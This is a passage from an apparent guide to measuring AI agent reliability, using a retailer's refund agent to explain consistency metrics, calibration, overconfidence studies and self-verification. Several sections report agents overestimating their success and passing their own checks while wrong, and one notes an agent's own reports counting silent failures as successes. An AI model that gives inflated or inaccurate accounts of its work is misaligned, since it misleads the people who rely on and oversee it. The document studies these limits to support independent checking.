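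*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows mathematically that a success curve of this kind can't separate the two explanations, but that repeated runs of the same task might. If the failure rate stays constant during each task, the chance that two runs of a task both succeed equals the chance that one run succeeds on a task twice as long. Two successes would be rarer than that if the rate fell during the task, and more common if it rose. In METR's data, Zhao found no clear sign of a falling rate for any model, and the rate seemed to rise for the five strongest models in the older release.

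That result depends on assumptions that the data can't test. One is that a long task behaves like a short task that goes on longer. A rising rate could also just mean that long tasks are harder for agents than the human times suggest. In the newer release, the evidence of a rising rate disappeared when Zhao used only tasks that people had actually been timed on. Zhao also relied on AI assistants for much of the mathematics and code, though he checked the results himself.

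*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) provides more direct evidence by varying the length of the same kind of task across 10,664 runs. In 28 of 36 combinations of model and task, the success rate fell by a constant factor with each added unit of length, as Ord's first model predicts. In the other eight, it held up until a critical length and then dropped sharply. The type of task affected the speed of decline almost as much as the model did.

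The retailer can't work out its agent's reliability from published time horizons, because Hamilton's curve and the one METR uses fit the data about equally well but give 99% horizons that differ by a factor of 20. It would do better to test the agent on refunds for one, five and fifteen items and see how its success rate changes.

### Running the same task again

Zhao cites a finding by Nguyen and Fithian that also matters for voting. When METR ran an agent several times on the same task, the runs all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with the roughly 60% expected if the runs were independent. A second attempt at a failed task is therefore less likely to succeed than the average score suggests.

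An average score can also hide how much an agent varies from run to run. Suppose the retailer tests two agents on ten requests, five times each.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Results | Always right on eight requests, always wrong on two | Right in four of five runs on every request |
| Average success | 80% | 80% |
| Requests with at least one success in five runs | 80% | 100% |
| Requests with five successes in five runs | 80% | 0% |
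| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.36 |

Benchmarks call the third row pass@k and the fourth pass^k, where *k* is the number of runs. Pass@k is useful when someone can pick out the good attempt, as a programmer can by running tests. Pass^k is more relevant to refunds, because a customer gets only one attempt. Agent A is also easier to manage, because the retailer can find the two kinds of request that it always gets wrong and send those requests to a person.

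The last row uses a formula from Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. If *p̂* is the share of runs that succeed on a task, the task's consistency is

*(2p̂ − 1)²*

and the agent's score is the average over all tasks. Five successes out of five give 1, four give (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36, and three give 0.04. Five failures also give 1, because the formula measures whether the agent repeats itself and not whether it is right. With only five runs, an agent that succeeded or failed at random would still average 0.2. An earlier preprint of the paper stated the calculation incorrectly, so its scores may not match the published ones.

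### Fifteen models, tested for more than accuracy

Rabanser and colleagues used this measure and eleven others to test 15 models on two benchmarks. The models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and were released between early 2024 and mid-2026. GAIA has 165 tasks that require web browsing, file handling and reasoning. τ-bench simulates customer service for an airline, including refunds and cancellations. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, so the main results use the remaining 26.

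Each agent attempted every task five times. Where possible, the researchers turned off the models' deliberate randomness, so differences between runs came from sources such as rounding and server load. They then repeated the tasks under three kinds of disturbance: tool and login faults with a probability of 20%, changes to data formats and names, and five rewordings of each instruction that kept its meaning. They also asked the agents how confident they were and used a judge model to look for broken rules.

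Over these two years of releases, reliability improved much less than accuracy. Reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. Outcome consistency stayed low for all the models, which often failed when repeating a task they had already solved. They tended to choose similar kinds of action each time but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because larger models have more ways to approach a task.

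The agents coped well with tool faults and format changes, but some did noticeably worse when the same request was worded differently. The retailer should therefore test different wordings of a complaint, such as "my headphones arrived broken" and "the headphones you sent don't work", as well as payment timeouts. Rabanser and colleagues caution that they tested only some of the faults and format changes an agent would meet in use.

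On τ-bench, the most common rule violation for every model was an incorrect charge or refund. Recent models broke fewer rules overall, and serious violations were rare.

The overall reliability score is the average of three parts: consistency, robustness to disturbances, and predictability, which depends on the agents' stated confidence. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately, as

*1 − P(violation) × (average severity of a violation)*

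where severity is 0.25, 0.5 or 1. They leave it out of the average because the worst harm comes from rare events, which an average conceals. For example, an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the other 1% would score 1 − 0.01 × 1 = 0.99. Including that score would raise the overall average of most agents. They propose treating any decline in safety as a hard constraint, so that better consistency can't compensate for it.

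The example also shows a weakness in the safety score itself, since 0.99 looks excellent even when reported separately. The retailer would do better to set a limit on each serious outcome, such as one wrong payment in 10,000 runs. Its agent makes about seven wrong payments in that many runs, according to the fault tree above.

The study is also limited to two benchmarks, with one way of connecting the models to tools on each, and the judge model that looked for violations can make mistakes. The τ-bench results come from only 26 tasks, too few to reveal a failure that happens once in 1,000 runs. Rabanser and colleagues also argue that the reliability an agent needs depends on who sees its work before it takes effect. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time and fails unpredictably may be useful to a clerk who reviews each refund, but unsafe as the clerk's replacement.

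## Asking the agent how likely it is to succeed

An agent that fails unpredictably in one run in ten would be easier to use if each run came with a reliable estimate of its chance of success. A clerk could then check the refunds with low estimates and let the others through. Developers have three main ways to get this estimate from a language model.

The most direct method is to instruct the agent to end each run with its percentage chance of success, such as "95%", which the model generates as text like the rest of its output. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, notes that the other methods need either extra runs or access to the model's internal numbers, which most commercial suppliers don't provide.

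A developer who does have that access can use the probabilities that a model assigns to each possible next word. The developer shows the model a proposed answer, asks whether it is true or false, and reads the probability of "true". A cruder method averages the probabilities of all the words the agent wrote during a run. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (2026) leaves the final message that submits the work out of this average, because it contains none of the solution.

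The remaining method is to repeat the task and count how often the results agree. If the agent assesses the same claim ten times and approves it nine times, the confidence is 90%. Ten runs cost ten times as much as one, and agreement does not guarantee a correct answer. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that a model can repeatedly produce the same wrong code and report steady confidence in it. As with voting, repeating the task does not help if the agent reads the same out-of-date policy page in every run.

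The other two methods would also fail on that page if nothing in the text shows that it is old. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) note in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that some uncertainty comes from tools and changing surroundings, and that a model cannot estimate it by introspection.

### From "do I know this?" to "will I succeed?"

Early work studied how well models judge single answers. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) found that the probabilities large models gave their answers matched their actual success rates well on multiple-choice questions with lettered options. When a model was asked whether its own answer was true, the probability it gave to "true" also helped to separate right answers from wrong ones, especially if the model first saw several of its other attempts at the question.

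The researchers then trained models to estimate, before proposing an answer, the chance that they knew it. A model trained only on trivia could still partly distinguish the mathematics and programming questions it would get right from those it would get wrong. But the chances it estimated on these subjects didn't closely match how often it was right.

An agent's success depends on a series of actions and on what the tools return, so predicting it takes more than judging whether the agent knows a fact. Lin and colleagues show with a counterexample that good estimates for the individual steps aren't enough to give a good estimate for the whole run. In the refund agent's case, a 98% chance of success at each of the six steps was consistent with anything from 88% to 98% for the whole run.

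### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration and discrimination are separate measures of how good an agent's confidence scores are. Calibration is how closely the stated confidence matches the actual success rate. If an agent is well calibrated, about 80% of the runs it rates 80% succeed. Discrimination is how reliably the agent rates successful runs higher than failed ones.

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures calibration. The assessor sorts the runs into groups by stated confidence, usually ten, and compares each group's average confidence with its success rate. If group *k* contains *nₖ* of the *n* runs,

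*ECE = Σ (nₖ / n) × |success rate in group k − average confidence in group k|*

Discrimination has its own measure, AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". It is the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher rating than a randomly chosen failure. As in *Agentic Self-Awareness* (2026), a tie counts as half:

*AUROC = P(success rated higher) + ½ P(equal ratings)*

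A score of 1 means a perfect ranking, and 0.5 is no better than chance. The Brier score reflects both qualities. It is the average squared distance between the confidence *pᵢ* and the result *yᵢ*, which is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure:

*Brier = (1/n) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²*

Lower is better, and an agent that always states 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens.

Suppose the refund agent handles ten difficult claims and gets three right. The table compares three sets of ratings for those ten runs.

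| Ratings | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% for every run | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.5 |
| 30% for every run | 0 | 0.21 | 0.5 |
| 95% for the three successes, 85% for the seven failures | 0.61 | 0.51 | 1 |

Changing every 90% rating to 30% makes the ratings perfectly calibrated, but the clerk still can't tell which three refunds are right. The ratings in the last row are as badly calibrated as those in the first, but they are far more useful, because once the retailer knows what 95% and 85% mean for this agent, it can find every failure.

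### One hundred coding tasks

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) measured both qualities in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, using 100 random tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of programming problems that typically require changes to several files. GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 attempted the tasks. For each model, a separate agent built on the same model estimated the chance of success. This agent could read and search the code but not run it, so it could not see the test results.

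This agent made estimates before the work began, at three points during it, and after seeing the finished patch (the proposed change to the code). In another version of the final review, it was instructed to look for bugs before giving its estimate. The table gives 95% intervals for AUROC where the paper reports them. The predictions made before the work and after the search for bugs are rounded and may be off by a point.

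| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Predicted before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Predicted after the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Predicted after looking for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUROC before | 0.62 (0.50–0.75) | 0.53 | 0.64 (0.49–0.78) |
| AUROC after | 0.58 (0.46–0.70) | 0.51 | 0.55 (0.42–0.67) |
| AUROC after looking for bugs | 0.55 (0.42–0.68) | 0.57 (0.43–0.70) | 0.64 (0.51–0.76) |

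All three models greatly overestimated their success at every stage in the table. Across models and methods, 62% of the estimates for failed tasks were 70% or higher, while 11% of the estimates for successful tasks were below 30%. The Brier scores ranged from 0.26 to 0.78, all worse than the 0.25 an agent would get by always stating 50%.

The ranking was also weak, with only one of the seven intervals entirely above 0.5. The intervals are wide because the 100 tasks produced few successes to compare, just 22 for Gemini.

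Seeing the finished patch did not improve the ranking. For each model, AUROC was slightly higher for estimates made before the work than for those made in the ordinary review afterwards, although none of the differences was statistically significant. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch draws attention away from what makes the task hard. On one task, adding a display setting to a web browser, the agent estimated a 45% chance of success beforehand and named the main risk, an exact identifier that it could not look up. After seeing a tidy patch, it estimated 82%, but the patch failed.

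### Doubt in the middle of a run

Estimates made during the work could be especially useful, because the retailer could stop a run before it paid anyone. In the study, Claude's average estimate fell from 58% a quarter of the way through the work to 17% at three quarters, then rose to 61% in the review of the finished patch.

But the doubt was almost as strong in the runs that succeeded. Average confidence in successful and failed runs stayed within five points throughout. Claude's estimates fell slightly more in successful runs (46 points) than in failed ones (38 points), so a rule that stopped the runs with the largest drops would have stopped a slightly disproportionate number of successful runs. Gemini was a partial exception, as its AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64 by the halfway point.

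In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) questioned the working agent itself after each tool call and found the opposite trend. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they progressed through coding tasks. Only four of the ten models ranked their tasks by likelihood of success significantly better at the end than after the first step. Whether confidence rises or falls may therefore depend on the model or on who makes the estimate, but neither study supports treating a fall in confidence as a warning sign.

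### Asking for bugs

Telling the reviewing agent to look for bugs gave the best calibration of the three methods in the table. Expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT, from 0.66 to 0.53 for Gemini and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. The cost per task rose from $0.23 to $0.52. In one case, a one-line fix failed after the ordinary reviewer had given it an 85% chance of success. The reviewer looking for bugs found that a later part of the program would drop the new field, and gave the fix a 25% chance.

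This could mean that the agent found real problems, or only that it lowered every estimate, which improves calibration whenever an agent is overconfident. For GPT it was the second. Its estimates fell by 11 points for patches that worked and 12 for patches that didn't. A simple rescaling of its ordinary estimates did much better, with an ECE of 0.01. Kaddour and colleagues used Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve to past ratings and results:

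*recalibrated confidence = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a × rating + b)))*

The assessor chooses *a* and *b* to match the known results. When *a* is positive, the curve keeps the ratings in the same order, so GPT's AUROC would remain 0.58. An ECE of 0.01 would probably be harder to reach on new tasks than on the ones used to fit the curve.

For the other two models, looking for bugs may have added information. Gemini's estimates fell by 18 points on tasks it failed and 5 on tasks it completed, and Claude's fell by 16 and 8. With so few tasks, either difference could be due to chance.

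Asking several models for a prediction did not protect against error. Before the work began, all three made the same prediction about whether a task would succeed in 87% of cases, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right. The models' overconfidence was not explained by bias towards their own patches either. In a test on 25 tasks, GPT rated its own patches 23 points higher than Gemini's, but Gemini also rated GPT's patches 19 points higher than its own.

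### Newer models

Models have remained overconfident in 2026. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) asked models to predict their success on tasks done by typing commands into a computer. On the easier of two task sets, GLM-5.2, a strong openly available model, overestimated its success by 13 points. Two small models, Tmax-9B and Qwen3.5-9B, overestimated theirs by 22 and 38 points. All three were slightly more overconfident on the harder set.

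GLM-5.2's smaller error partly reflects its higher success rate of about 73%, which leaves less room for overestimation. Its Brier score was 0.21, compared with 0.30 to 0.40 for the small models. If each attempt counts separately, a model that always stated 73% would score slightly better, at 0.20. On one task, GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none, yet both predicted 88%. Both models may have based their estimates on how the task sounded rather than on what they could do.

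*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested several leading models on answering questions from evidence. The models routinely stated 90–100% confidence but were right far less often. GPT-5.6 Sol put almost all its answers in that range, while Claude Fable 5 spread its ratings more widely. The test covered single answers, so the figures may not apply to whole runs, but ratings that hardly vary give little basis for ranking runs by their chance of success. Rabanser and colleagues found that recent models had improved in calibration but not consistently in discrimination, the ability to give successes higher ratings than failures.

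Overconfidence matters because agents act on their estimates of success. Barkan and colleagues offered models a series of small programming contracts that paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure, chosen so that each model could do about half of them. The models accepted or declined contracts roughly rationally given their own estimates, but those estimates were too high. After seeing their earlier failures, the Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 accepted fewer contracts and earned more. GPT-4.1 behaved much as before and roughly broke even.

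A high AUROC can also reflect the length of the run rather than good judgement. In Matsnev's tests on ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, combining GPT-5.1's confidence at every step gave an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.96. Scoring each run as 1 divided by its number of steps gave 0.96 to 0.99, because failed runs were longer. Lin and colleagues likewise found that stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline using only the step number. The retailer should therefore compare its agent's ratings with a simple baseline such as run length.

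### Unclear requests and unstable conclusions

A single percentage may not show why the agent is unsure. If a customer who bought two pairs of headphones writes "please refund my headphones", the agent may be sure how to issue a refund but have no way of knowing which pair she means, so it should ask her.

Matsnev therefore had agents report two numbers at each step. The first was their confidence in the next action, and the second was their uncertainty about the request, from 0 for a complete request to 1 for one missing critical details. If the uncertainty was 0.5 or higher, the agent had to ask for clarification. To test this, he removed details from half the tasks in ALFWorld and in a simulated online shop.

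On average, using the two numbers made five models better at asking when they should. In the shop, GLM-4.7's F1 score for asking rose from 0.41 to 0.76, while GPT-5.1's rose only from 0.13 to 0.15. GPT-5.1 identified about one in ten of the incomplete requests, and nearly three quarters of its questions were about requests that were already complete.

The extra reporting may also make agents less likely to succeed. Average success across all the tests was 28.6% when agents reported a single confidence score and 27.0% when they reported both numbers. That gap is small enough to be partly chance, but on a set of realistic website tasks, GPT-5.1's success rate fell from 32.1% to 19.2%.

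Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues (2026) tested whether an agent can judge how stable its conclusions are in *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*. An agent based on GPT-5.2-Codex analysed 11 datasets, each with a yes-or-no research question, and answered on a scale from 0 (strong no) to 100 (strong yes). The researchers repeated each analysis 100 times with changes that should not affect the answer, such as renamed columns. They did the same with shuffled data, which contained no real relationships.

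A supervising agent then read each analysis and estimated how many of 100 repeats would give a more positive answer. The researchers compared these estimates with the actual repeats using a rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings match and 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation was 0.34 for the real data and 0.18 for the shuffled data. Most estimates fell between 30 and 70, regardless of the true figure.

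The supervisor did worst on the shuffled data, where a warning would have helped most. Repeating the analysis was more informative than relying on the supervisor. For most datasets, about five runs were enough to tell whether the conclusion held up, though the most ambiguous ones needed far more.

### Training an agent to rate itself

Developers can also reward a model for accurate ratings during training. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, had a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, attempt each ALFWorld task several times and state its chance of completing the task at every step. The reward for a rating *c* was based on the Brier score:

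*reward = 1 − (c − y)²*

If the true chance of success is 30%, the model earns 0.79 on average by stating 30% and 0.43 by stating 90%. No other rating earns more than 0.79, so the model gains nothing by exaggerating.

Training reduced the ECE from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12 in the four versions tested, without lowering the success rate. Hathidara cautions that much of the improvement came from the model learning that success was rare. Its average rating fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%, while only about 6% of steps belonged to successful runs. A constant rating of 6% would also have given an ECE near zero.

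The ratings improved less at distinguishing attempts that would succeed from those that would fail. AUROC over the first three steps rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79, mainly because the model got better at recognising which tasks it would fail. When Hathidara compared successful and failed attempts at the same task, he found no clear improvement. In TextWorld, another text-based environment, the ratings got better at separating such attempts, but only in the early steps.

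A refund agent trained this way might learn that orders with 15 items often go wrong, but it probably would not learn to tell which of two runs on the same order had gone wrong. All these results come from small models, so larger ones may behave differently.

### Recalibrating on one's own tasks

The retailer can still use imperfect ratings to decide which refunds a clerk should check first. How much this helps depends on discrimination. Suppose 2% of refunds fail and the clerk can check one in ten. Checking at random would catch 10% of the failures. If the ratings of successes and failures follow bell curves of equal width, checking the lowest-rated tenth would catch about 18% with an AUROC of 0.6, and about 55% with an AUROC of 0.85.

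To treat the ratings as probabilities, the retailer needs to recalibrate them against known results. For example, the clerk might check 1,000 refunds and find 20 failures.

| Stated confidence | Runs | Correct | Recalibrated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% or more | 800 | 792 | 99% |
| 80–94% | 150 | 143 | 95% |
| Below 80% | 50 | 45 | 90% |

The lowest-rated group contains 5% of the runs and 25% of the failures, so the clerk should check those runs first. But the highest-rated group contains eight failures, more than either of the other groups, so a rating of 95% doesn't justify skipping the remaining checks.

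The results must come from the clerk or another independent source, because the agent's own reports would count silent failures as successes. The sample must also resemble the requests customers send, and the retailer should test the new figures on runs it did not use to calculate them. As with failure rates, the retailer must collect results again if it changes the model or the instructions. It must also do so if it rewords the confidence question.

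Even 1,000 checked refunds leave a lot of uncertainty once they are split into groups. Five failures in a group of 50 runs are compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from about 3% to 22%. Using more groups would leave fewer failures in each. Platt scaling avoids this problem by fitting one curve to all the runs.

A rating can also come directly from the checked runs. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) estimates confidence in a new run from a bank of past ones. On AppWorld, where failed runs leave few visible signs, this gave an average AUROC of 0.86 across four models, compared with 0.72 for stated confidence. The method ranked runs better as the bank grew. The retailer could start such a bank with the refunds the clerk has already checked.

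Neither method helps much with the rarest failures. If the agent makes seven wrong payments in 10,000 runs, the 1,000 checked refunds have about an even chance of containing none. The retailer would then have no evidence that payments to strangers tend to get low ratings. Stated confidence also doesn't protect against fraud, because a dishonest customer may be able to write a message that raises it.

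## Having the work checked, by the agent itself or by a second model

The retailer can have the finished work checked instead of relying on an agent's estimate of its success. An ordinary program, a second model or the agent itself can do the checking. When the agent checks its own work, the check is called self-verification.

Checking involves three tasks. Suppose the refund agent computes a refund of €100 for headphones that cost €80 in a sale. Detecting the error means noticing that the refund is wrong. Locating it means tracing it to the fourth step, where the agent used the list price. Repairing it means changing the amount to €80 without breaking anything else.

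A model can be good at recognising its own mistakes but bad at correcting them. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) tested three older models on the mistakes they made in 500 school mathematics problems. GPT-3.5 recognised 82% of its wrong solutions, but corrected only 27% when asked to check and fix them. Claude 3 Haiku recognised only 10% but corrected 29%, probably because solving a problem again sometimes gives the right answer even if the model cannot tell what was wrong.

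### Ten agents checking their own work

Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, studied agents that work by typing commands into a computer. Ten models attempted the 89 tasks of a benchmark called TerminalBench 2.1 three times each. A final score shows only whether the agent ended with a correct solution. The researchers also wanted to know whether the solution was correct before the agent checked it, so they went back through the traces:

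1. Three judge models read each trace and marked the moment when the agent first had a complete solution it could have submitted.
2. The judges recorded whether the agent then checked this solution and whether the check exposed an error.
3. A program replayed the agent's commands up to the marked moment in a fresh copy of the environment and ran the benchmark's official tests on the result.

In one task, GLM-5.2 had to complete a proof that *n + m = m + n* in Coq, a language for proofs that a computer can check. The agent ran the Coq compiler on its first complete proof, and the compiler rejected one line. The agent then rewrote that part, and the proof compiled successfully.

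The table gives averages over the ten agents.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Complete solutions that the agent checked | 99.5% |
| Wrong solutions in which the check exposed an error | 61.4% |
| Error signals that were right | 92.7% |
| Correct solutions that passed the check | 90.3% |
| Passed solutions that were correct | 51.5% |
| Detected errors that the agent repaired | 49.4% |

The agents checked their work almost every time, although their standard instructions did not tell them to. Their work after the first complete solution raised the share of correct solutions from 31.9% to 57.3%, but almost half of the solutions that passed a check were wrong.

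Stronger models tended to detect a smaller share of their own errors. GPT-5.5 got 49% of its first solutions right and detected 50% of its errors, while the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B got 12% right and detected 70%. One possible reason is that strong models make few simple mistakes, so their errors are harder to expose. But GPT-5.5 fixed 75% of the errors it detected, compared with 24% for Qwen3.5-9B.

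These detection rates may be slightly too high because the judges counted an error as detected if a check's output contradicted the task, even if the agent did not notice at first. The judges also made mistakes. On 20 traces with human-reviewed labels, each judge got between 77% and 87% of the annotations completely right.

Luo and colleagues then trained three smaller models to check their work better. Each small model wrote a solution, and GLM-5.2 took over to check and repair it. Training the small models on GLM-5.2's part of these runs raised their success on TerminalBench by 10 to 17 points, while training them on complete GLM-5.2 runs raised it by only 1 to 9 points. Training on complete runs also cut the smallest model's success on a set of software tasks from 62% to 36%, while training on the checks and repairs left it at 60%. A model therefore seems to learn more from corrections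 of its own kind of mistake than from another model's complete runs.

### What a pass is worth

How much a pass means depends on how often the agent is right before the check. Let *p* be the share of first solutions that are correct, *a* the share of correct solutions that pass, and *b* the share of wrong solutions that pass. Bayes' rule gives

*P(correct, given a pass) = pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)*

In the terminal study, *a* was 0.9025 and *b* was 1 − 0.6143 = 0.3857, ignoring the few checks that gave no usable result. If 30% of first solutions are correct, 0.3 × 0.9025 ≈ 27% of all solutions are correct and pass, and 0.7 × 0.3857 ≈ 27% are wrong and pass, so a solution that passes is about as likely to be wrong as correct. The same rule gives the chance that a solution is wrong when the check reports an error.

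| First solutions that are correct | Passed solutions that are correct | Flagged solutions that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 21% | 98% |
| 30% | 50% | 94% |
| 50% | 70% | 86% |
| 90% | 95% | 41% |
| 98% | 99% | 11% |

The check is equally accurate in every row. With a weak agent, an error signal is nearly always right, but a pass is little evidence that the work is correct. With a strong agent, a pass is usually right, but most error signals are false alarms. If the refund agent gets 90% of refunds right and its checks are as good as those in the study, it will flag 149 of every 1,000 refunds, and 88 of those flagged refunds will actually be correct.

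The 95% partly reflects the fact that the agent was already right 90% of the time. The check reduces the failure rate from 10% overall to 4.5% among the refunds that pass. The retailer should measure *a* and *b* on its own refunds, because the rates for terminal tasks may not apply.

### Rereading without new evidence

The agents in the terminal study could run programs and look at the results. A check that takes fewer resources is to show the model its own answer and ask it to look for mistakes, without giving it any new information.

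Early results were mixed. In 2023, a method called Self-Refine improved some outputs by having a model criticise and rewrite its own work. But Huang and colleagues reported in 2024 that models' reasoning could get worse when they reconsidered an answer without outside feedback (recounted in Zhang, 2026, *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*). Tyen and colleagues found in the same year that models were poor at finding mistakes but could correct them once shown where they were.

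One reason self-checking can fail is that the model rereads its work with the same information and weaknesses that produced it. As with repeated runs, an out-of-date policy page would mislead it again. Asking a model to reconsider can also make it abandon a correct answer.

Zhang measured both effects in 29 openly available models. The tests covered reading comprehension, school mathematics and questions about cause and effect. The recovery rate is the share of wrong answers that revision corrects, and the harm rate is the share of correct answers that it breaks. If *p* is again the share of answers that are correct at first, then

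*change in accuracy = (1 − p) × recovery rate − p × harm rate*

Two Llama models show how much depends on *p*. Both corrected 35% of their wrong answers. On the mathematics test, Llama-3.1-8B also changed 19% of its correct answers to wrong ones, but its accuracy rose from 17% to 43% because it had so few correct answers at the start. On the reading test, Llama-3.1-70B changed only 5.4% of its correct answers to wrong ones, but it had started with 89% correct, so it introduced more errors than it fixed and its accuracy fell by about one point.

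If the refund agent got 900 of 1,000 decisions right and revised its answers at the larger model's rates, rereading would correct 35 wrong decisions and make 49 correct ones wrong. At those rates, rereading raises accuracy only if the agent starts with less than about 87% correct.

Revision lowered accuracy in 39 of the 82 combinations of model and test. Zhang also tried five wordings of the request to revise with 11 models on the reading test, and all five lowered average accuracy. A neutral request lowered it least, while stronger encouragement to change the answer caused more errors than it corrected.

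However, some models gained a lot, such as Qwen3-Coder-30B, which rose from 56% to 84% on questions about cause and effect. Zhang also tried using a program to decide whether to ask for a revision, based on features of the first answer such as the model's confidence. On the reading test, always revising lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score from 81% to 72%, while selective revision raised it to 86%. But the same approach blocked all of Qwen3-Coder's improvement. Zhang describes the results for selective revision as exploratory because the surviving records are not enough to confirm that every test used fresh examples.

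### Finding the wrong step

Models can locate errors better when they write their reasoning in separate steps. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) had eight models produce one complete step at a time. To correct an answer, the model named the first wrong step, and a program deleted that step and everything after it. The model then continued from the remaining steps.

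For most of the models, 60–80% of these cuts removed every error, compared with 30–45% when the model had written its reasoning as continuous text. A new attempt was two to four times as likely to succeed if no error remained. Three other models judged where each error began, which served as the reference, but all three agreed on the exact step only 51% of the time. The comparison between the two formats is therefore more reliable than the percentages.

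When the researchers told the models which answers were wrong, the method improved accuracy by 20–40%. The models did much worse when they had to identify the wrong answers themselves. A single self-check flagged 68% of wrong answers but also 33% of correct ones. Overall, the models changed 10.9% of correct answers to wrong ones and fixed only 6.2% of wrong answers. Asking for nine judgements and revising only if all nine found an error reduced these rates to 6.0% and 3.5%.

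Most of the damage came when the model judged its answer wrong but could not find a wrong step, or when it kept revising until it reached the limit without accepting the result. Samanta and colleagues therefore restored the original answer in both cases, and the method then fixed more answers than it broke in nearly every round. The refund agent could follow the same rule by keeping its first decision, or passing the case to a person, unless a check identifies a specific error.

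A model's own guess about where the error lies can also mislead it. When Li gave the older models their own guesses, GPT-3.5 corrected 15% of its errors instead of 27%, and Claude 3 Haiku corrected 13% instead of 29%. Li reports that the guesses hurt all three models, but the paper's table shows DeepSeek improving from 5 corrections in 30 to 8.

### Recalculating and reading back

A check is more useful if it produces evidence the agent did not have when it did the work, such as by running a test, or by recalculating a figure or reading a stored result in a different way.

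Dastidar (2026), in *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?*, describes such a check in Leni, a commercial agent for business analysis. When Leni edits a spreadsheet, the software it uses can write formulas but cannot calculate them, so the agent may not see that a formula gives the wrong value. The check works as follows:

1. Claude Opus 4.6 edits the spreadsheet and saves it.
2. LibreOffice, an ordinary office program, recalculates every formula.
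3. Separate code reads the resulting values from the saved file.
4. A small model trained for this job compares the values with the user's request.
5. If the small model finds a discrepancy, Claude makes a correction and the small model checks again.

The company tested Leni on 400 spreadsheet tasks, and the check ran on 397 of them. Of those 397 spreadsheets, 357 were correct and 40 were wrong. The check flagged eight of the wrong ones, missed the other 32, and flagged none of the correct ones. Claude repaired six of the eight flagged spreadsheets.

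The check therefore caught only 20% of errors, compared with 61% in the terminal study, but it did no visible harm. Its recovery rate was 6/40 = 15%. In 1,000 refund decisions with 100 errors, a check with these rates would fix 15 and break none, which is better than fixing 35 and breaking 49. With only 357 correct spreadsheets in the sample, the true false alarm rate could be as high as about 1%. Even if every false alarm led to a broken refund, the check would break about nine of the 900 correct decisions, fewer than the 15 it would fix.

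The check added only 1.5 points to Leni's overall score, raising it from 89.75% to 91.25%. Better instructions and surrounding software added 9.5 points over Claude alone, which scored 80.25% on a public leaderboard. That larger gain is less certain than the check's, because the leaderboard score came from a separate test with a very short prompt.

When Claude replaced the small model in the fourth step and compared the values itself, the number of repaired spreadsheets fell from six to two. Dastidar suggests that a model tends to excuse its own work. But each version ran only once, and the small model had also been trained specifically to compare spreadsheets. Testing a model from another company without that training would help separate the effects of training and independence.

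Another of Leni's checks improved results without outside evidence. Before answering a question, Leni splits it into claims, and a small model classifies each one as valid or doubtful. On 100 questions containing invented facts or methods, Leni rejected the false premise in 97%, versus 87% for Claude Opus 4.6 alone. It also answered 100 genuine specialist questions without wrongly rejecting any. The refund agent could likewise treat "the manager has approved a double refund" as a separate claim, then look for the approval in the retailer's records.

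All these results come from a company testing its own product, with private training data and models. They show that the check helped this system, but other systems may gain more or less.

### Checking a refund

A coding agent can usually correct a mistake before it submits the result, but money sent to a stranger is much harder to recover. The retailer should therefore run as many checks as possible before the fifth step, when the agent issues the refund.

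Each check needs evidence that does not depend on the agent's earlier choices. If the agent has fetched the wrong order, the account-name check has no such evidence, but a program that starts from the customer's login would find the right order independently.

| Requirement | Source of new evidence | What the check could still miss |
|---|---|---|
| The money goes to the buyer | Orders linked to the customer's login | Someone else using her login |
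| The amount is correct | Prices paid for the returned items | An item the agent overlooked in her message |
| The policy is current | Date of the latest approved policy | A clause the agent misread |
| The headphones are broken | A photograph, or the returned headphones | A forged photograph |
| The retailer pays once | Accepted and pending refunds at the payment service | A voucher another agent has already sent |

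Ordinary programs can run most of these checks, so the results do not depend on what the agent says it did. A person or a second model may still have to look at the photograph.

The last check has to run again after payment, and the agent should not act on the result by itself. If the program left out refunds waiting for the overnight payment, it would report them as missing, and the agent might try to fix this by paying them a second time. The program must count pending refunds, and the retailer can send any remaining mismatch to a person.

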